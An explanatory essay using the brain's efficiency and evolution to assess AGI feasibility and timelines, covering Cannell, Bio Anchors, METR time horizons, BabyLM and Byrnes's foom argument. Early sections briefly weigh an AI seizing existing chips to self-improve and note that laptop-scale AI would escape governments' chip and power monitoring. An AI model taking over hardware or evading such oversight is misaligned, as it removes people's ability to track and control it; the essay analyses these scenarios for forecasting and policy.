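His own figures show how much power could buy. A brain-like machine that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would use a thousand times as much energy, about 10 kilowatts, which is what a few kitchen ovens use. One that ran a million times faster would need 10 megawatts, and large data centres already use more than that. (Getting rid of the heat would be difficult in anything the size of a head, but a data centre has more room.)

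Cannell mainly wanted to refute the scenario in which an AI makes itself vastly more capable within hours or days. He argued that better hardware couldn't make this possible, because there is little room to improve on the brain's efficiency and because new chips take months or years to design and make. The second reason is enough by itself, since an AI that knew how to build a computer a million times more efficient would still need a factory to make it.

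He also argued that the AI couldn't take over enough existing chips, because fewer than a million of the top models existed in 2023. That reason is weaker now that Nvidia sells several million a year. Landauer's limit also doesn't prevent an AI from improving its software, which several commenters thought was a more likely route. Cannell argues separately that software has little room to improve either, but he admits that these arguments are less quantitative.

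Efficiency matters more for the size of the machine, and so for who could own or hide one. If a computer could achieve Yudkowsky's full half-a-million-fold gain over the brain's efficiency, it could do a brain's work on 40 millionths of a watt, and a coin-sized battery could run it for nearly two years. At Cannell's limit of about 20 watts, a laptop's power supply would be enough. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, the same work on 2025 chips takes more than a kilowatt, and hundreds of chips to hold the memory.

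To keep track of powerful AI, governments can currently watch for large chip purchases and large electricity bills. That would become much harder once a laptop was enough, and even Cannell's view gives little reassurance about this. The brain shows that physics allows human-level thinking on a laptop's power, at least in living tissue. Whether engineers can do the same with silicon, or with something easier to manufacture than neurons, depends much more on the factor of 70 between today's chips and the brain than on the factor of millions between the brain and Landauer's limit.

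## The brain as evidence that general AI is possible and when it will come

The brain's 20 watts show how little power thinking can need. People also use the brain to argue for three conclusions about intelligence itself. The first is that engineers can build a general intelligence, because evolution produced one. The second is that we can roughly estimate how much computing an AI will need, and therefore when it will arrive, from how much a brain does. The third is that much better learning methods exist than the ones AI companies use, because children learn so much from so little.

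### If blind evolution could do it

In the 1970s Hans Moravec argued that evolution had produced several kinds of intelligent animal under severe constraints, so engineers could expect to match it fairly soon. He compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success shows that workable designs for a mind can't be very hard to find, so clever people will probably find one. In the other, engineers could rerun evolution on a computer, which wouldn't require them to be clever.

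Rerunning evolution seems to require far too much computation to be feasible. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing speed needed to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, assuming that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time. Simulating each neuron takes between 1 and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. They give the total as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, though their own inputs imply a low end of 10³⁴. Ten million of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips have a combined peak speed of about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, which is 400 billion times too slow even for the corrected low end. A programmer could leave out much of evolution, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites, and select directly for intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether this would reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

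Both versions also assume that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard for evolution to reach, and our existence is poor evidence for that. Whether intelligence appears on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose someone tosses a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who actually exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the *self-indication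 assumption*, you also treat your existence as evidence for possibilities with more people in them. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely once you see it.

The self-indication assumption supports the evolutionary argument so strongly that the biological evidence hardly matters, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more people like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if the other evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. Anyone who finds this absurd can use the self-sampling assumption alone, but then our existence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and the argument needs other support.

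### Crows, octopuses and locks

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors, so clever animals in other lineages are evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

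These animals suggest that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain took no extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the steps before and after that. All of them inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so neurons might still have been very hard to evolve. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although the first to do so may have prevented any others by taking over the planet. Crow brains might also work in a way that evolution could never have scaled up to ours.

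The physicist Brandon Carter concluded in 1983 that intelligence is probably rare, because it took a large share of Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we'd expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Its late appearance is consistent with intelligence typically taking much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, because on the few planets where it does evolve, it must do so before that time runs out.

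His model also limits how many lucky breaks our ancestors can have had. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Most people fail. Among the few who succeed, the hard locks all take about equally long, whether they would normally need ten hours or a million years. For *n* hard steps in sequence, the chance of finishing within a time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*. The share of successful planets that finish within a fraction *x* of their habitable time is therefore

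*xⁿ*.

If Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence took 4.4 billion, *x* is 0.8. With three hard steps, about half of successful planets would be as early as ours. With seven it would be 21 per cent, with twenty about 1 per cent, and with a hundred about two in ten billion. So evolution can't have needed extreme luck hundreds of times. By the same model, at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, but one is enough to make human intelligence rare if it was hard enough.

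Some scientists doubt that there were any hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose a model in which none of the stages on the way to humans was intrinsically improbable. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson says this model explains the delays by stages that had to wait for the right conditions or took a long time. But he defends a sequence of roughly three to nine hard steps as a reasonable fit to most of the record. If Mills and colleagues are right, the evolutionary argument is stronger than Shulman and Bostrom could show.

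Recent progress in AI has made this dispute less important for forecasting. No selection effect guaranteed that artificial neural networks would learn to write programs or prove theorems, because we would still exist if they had stopped improving in 2015.

### Dating AI by the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec used the retina to estimate that a brain does about 10¹³ calculations a second, and projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. He expected human-level AI at around the same time. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, and gives 2008 as the year it arrived. Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed Moravec's figure in 2002, running at about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, but nobody knew how to build human-level AI with such a machine.

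Moravec had counted only the computing needed to run a mind. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy known as Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra also counted the computing needed to train one. She made several estimates, which she called anchors. A low estimate multiplied the brain's computing speed by the length of a childhood. The highest added up the activity of every nervous system in the history of evolution, which came to more than 10⁴⁰ operations. The estimates in between were for training a brain-sized neural network and depended on how long the AI has to act before it learns whether it has succeeded.

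Cotra gave each anchor a weight and projected when someone could afford the *effective compute* it implied (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). Her median date for AI that could transform the world was about 2050.

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach because "the resource gets consumed differently". Nobody would predict that AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can) will arrive in the year engineers learn to supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He thought a prediction based on matching the brain's computing power was no better justified. How much computing an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand intelligence, and we can't learn from the brain how fast that understanding will grow or how much computing each advance will save.

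Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a rough bound for a precise estimate. He argued that once people can afford a crude method that would probably work, they are likely to have used either that method or a cheaper one. The report didn't assume that the crude method would be the one to succeed. Karnofsky saw watts differently, but he would have been interested in a forecast based on them too if AI had steadily improved as it used more watts and had matched insects' abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought Moravec's date looked impressive for a forecast made decades ahead about a technology that nobody knew how to build.

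A bound of this kind works only if the crude method would succeed, and Yudkowsky doubted that. He suspected that the exact design of OpenAI's GPT models, scaled up and trained in the same way, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, the 2020 version. Developers have since changed the design and added new kinds of training, so nobody has tested his exact claim. But GPT-3's successors have kept improving as developers used more computing, which is the pattern Cotra relied on. Yudkowsky was right that the brain alone isn't enough to predict when general AI will arrive, but he was too quick to dismiss computing as a measure of progress.

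### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast

By 2026, most forecasters expected AGI well before 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) asks why Cotra's method got so much right but still gave a date that now looks about twenty years too late. He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's model and a later one by Tom Davidson with measurements by the research group Epoch AI.

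| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured or projected by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 follows from the other two assumed figures. Because the rates multiply, we can compare their logarithms. Measured this way, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall.

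Alexander describes the gap that AI had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude, so the forecast date depends heavily on the yearly growth rate. At 3.6 times a year, crossing the gap takes 12/log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7 times a year, it takes about 12. Counting from 2020, that gives 2042 and 2032. Davidson's full model, which also allows for AI speeding up research, originally gave 2043. When Crox put in Epoch's figures, it gave 2030.

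Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 researchers could match a 2012 image-recognition program with 44 times less computing, implying that efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress, partly because image recognition was a narrow problem that many people had worked on directly. Later research found instead that algorithms improve faster on hard problems at the frontier than on easy ones. If she had kept the 1.7, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years, correcting less than half of the error.

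Her biological figures mattered much less. Alexander finds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the result. He can't tell whether this was good judgement or luck.

The corrected date of 2030 also supports the method less than it may seem to, because Crox changed the inputs with five more years of data, and people judge the new date plausible because it agrees with other current forecasts. The original model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as most people now expect. It would have been much more useful in 2020 if it had treated the rate of algorithmic progress as highly uncertain.

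### From minutes to days

Alexander also considers how long a task AI can complete, using measurements by METR, which tests AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Alexander wrote that time horizons had risen to hours and were about to reach a day.

They have now passed it. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. In November, METR published results on harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working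 days, on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which could turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

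Alexander writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. If we take that as 120 to 520 hours of work, models at 27 hours need about two to four more doublings. At the current rate, they would get there between mid-2027 and early 2028.

The group has since moved its forecast to about the same time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the past one. None of this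 reasoning uses the brain. Forecasters needed a biological anchor in 2020 because they had little else to measure, but they can now measure AI progress directly.

### A hundred million words

A child hears or reads something like 100 million words by the age of 12. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models on 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is very roughly 27 trillion words. The models' training data therefore contained about 270,000 times as many words as the child had heard or read. Someone who read for eight hours every day for 50 years, at 240 words a minute, would read about 2 billion words, and the training data contained about 13,000 times as many.

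This is a difference in *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. At most part of the difference counts as an existence proof of much better learning methods, because some of it has other causes.

The model learns far more than the child. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, and language models contain more knowledge of law, medicine and programming than any single person has. But the child gets much more than words. It sees a cup, drops it and hears an adult name it, while a model trained on text has to learn what cups are from how people write about them. The extra sensory data can't be the whole explanation, though, because people born blind miss most of it and are just as intelligent.

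Size also affects how much data a network needs. A brain has at least a hundred times as many synapses as most large language models have adjustable parameters. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models need fewer examples than smaller ones to reach the same performance. Companies have mostly trained smaller models on more text, because text was plentiful and large models are expensive to run. A brain-sized network might need much less text even with present methods, though it would need more computing for each word.

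Since 2023, an annual contest called BabyLM has tested how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Entrants train models on 10 million or 100 million words, including speech directed at children. In the first contest, the best entries scored higher overall on tests of grammar, basic comprehension and generalisation than models trained on trillions of words, so models don't need that much text to learn grammar.

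The winners did well partly by going through the same text hundreds of times, which no child does. The organisers found that 2024 entries trained with more computing tended to do better, and they later limited how many times a model could see each word. None of the 2024 entries in the text-and-image section beat the organisers' baseline models, which is disappointing for anyone who hopes that pictures will close the gap between models and children. No BabyLM model can hold a conversation like a 12-year-old's. The contest shows that some of the gap existed because models were using data wastefully, but a large part of it remains.

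### Should evolution count as training?

Some of the brain's abilities are present at birth. Babies a few minutes old turn to follow a face-like pattern more than a scrambled one. Some researchers conclude that a fair comparison with AI should count hundreds of millions of years of evolution as part of the child's training.

Inherited or early-learned assumptions help people learn fast. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple video game, then disguised its objects so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or monsters. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than twenty when the most important cues were hidden. Most of the changes barely affected a program with no such assumptions. But the adult players had spent decades learning about ladders and keys, so the experiment can't separate what they had inherited from what they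 had learned.

The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have built into the brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or 775 megabytes. Perhaps a tenth of it does anything, and most of that builds and runs the rest of the body. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers takes up a terabyte or so, about 10,000 times as much as the working tenth of the genome. Humans and chimpanzees differ by some 35 million single letters, about 9 megabytes, and most of those differences probably have no effect. The genome has room for a good learning method, a plan for wiring the brain, and some instructions about what to pay attention to, but not for a large store of what our ancestors saw.

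Evolution's search is therefore more like AI research than like a model's training text. It tried out designs for learners, and its results take up very little space. If we count it on the child's side of the comparison, we should also count decades of AI research, including the discarded experiments, on the machine's side.

People also learn skills they did not evolve to perform. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and algebra and programming are younger, so natural selection has had almost no time to adapt the brain to them. A student can still learn algebra from one textbook and a teacher. Trained models can similarly learn an invented notation from a few examples in a prompt, but they normally don't retain it after the conversation ends.

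### A better algorithm, and what it would run on

Steven Byrnes (2025) draws the strongest conclusion from the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to discover, and that large language models don't have it. He sees the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning method repeated about 100 million times. The method has to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building it fit in the genome, but nobody yet knows how it works. With the same brain design, unmodified, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

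He expects an AI based on this discovery could reach human level by training on one gaming graphics card. Once it did anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research would make it superintelligent. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to train one, so watching the big data centres would hardly help. He guesses all this is probably 5 to 25 years away, and he doesn't expect language models to get there first, however much extra training they get.

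Whether the brain supports the part about the graphics card depends on how much computing the brain does. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a large model released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A fast gaming card can do roughly 200 trillion operations a second.

| Brain's computing (FLOP/s) | Total by age 30 | Grok 4's training, compared with that | Time on one gaming card |
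|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much | 1.6 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times | 160 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times | 16,000 years |

If Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ is right, the brain shows that learning can take far less computing than AI companies use, but a gaming card would still be much too slow. Byrnes's guess can be right only if the true figure is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range or machines can use a better method than the brain's. If the true figure is at the top of the range, the brain might learn from fewer words simply because it does much more computing on each one. The child's 100 million words are therefore good evidence that machines could learn from less data, but much weaker evidence that they could do so with little computing.

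In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for Forethought, assumed that algorithms could become between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI takes over AI research completely. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that such AI would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent likely that it would fit in more than ten. The brain is evidence for only part of that range of efficiency gains. By the table's middle row, matching the brain's efficiency would be a 500-fold improvement on Grok 4, which is less than three orders of magnitude. The case for larger gains rests on arguments about how far evolution fell short of what is possible, and these are much more speculative.

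Critics ask Byrnes why nobody has found this algorithm if it would be so valuable. He answered in 2025 that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be elegant. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. This supports his point that an answer can exist long before anyone finds it. But it counts against his expectation that language models would matter no more to finding the new algorithm than earlier research tools such as Google. AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may also help find a better learning algorithm.

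### What AI can do by late 2026

AI now completes many software tasks that would take a skilled person several days. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, it usually matches or beats the skilled people who tried them. It can also help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

AI is weaker at tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but they have no automatic way to mark a choice of research direction. Kinniment and colleagues still find that AI is improving at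 tasks that are hard to score.

These results settle both the possibility claim and the buildability claim for a large part of human mental work, without any appeal to biology. In programming and mathematics, AI has passed most human experts on some measures. People who thought that reasoning needed living neurons or a detailed copy of a brain were wrong.

The brain is still the only proof that one system can do everything general intelligence requires, including founding and running a large company without help, which is Byrnes's test for it. No AI is known to have passed that test. If models' judgement keeps improving with more training, companies may build general AI without making models learn as efficiently as a child. The child's efficiency would then matter mostly for later AI, because it suggests that the same abilities could eventually need far less data.
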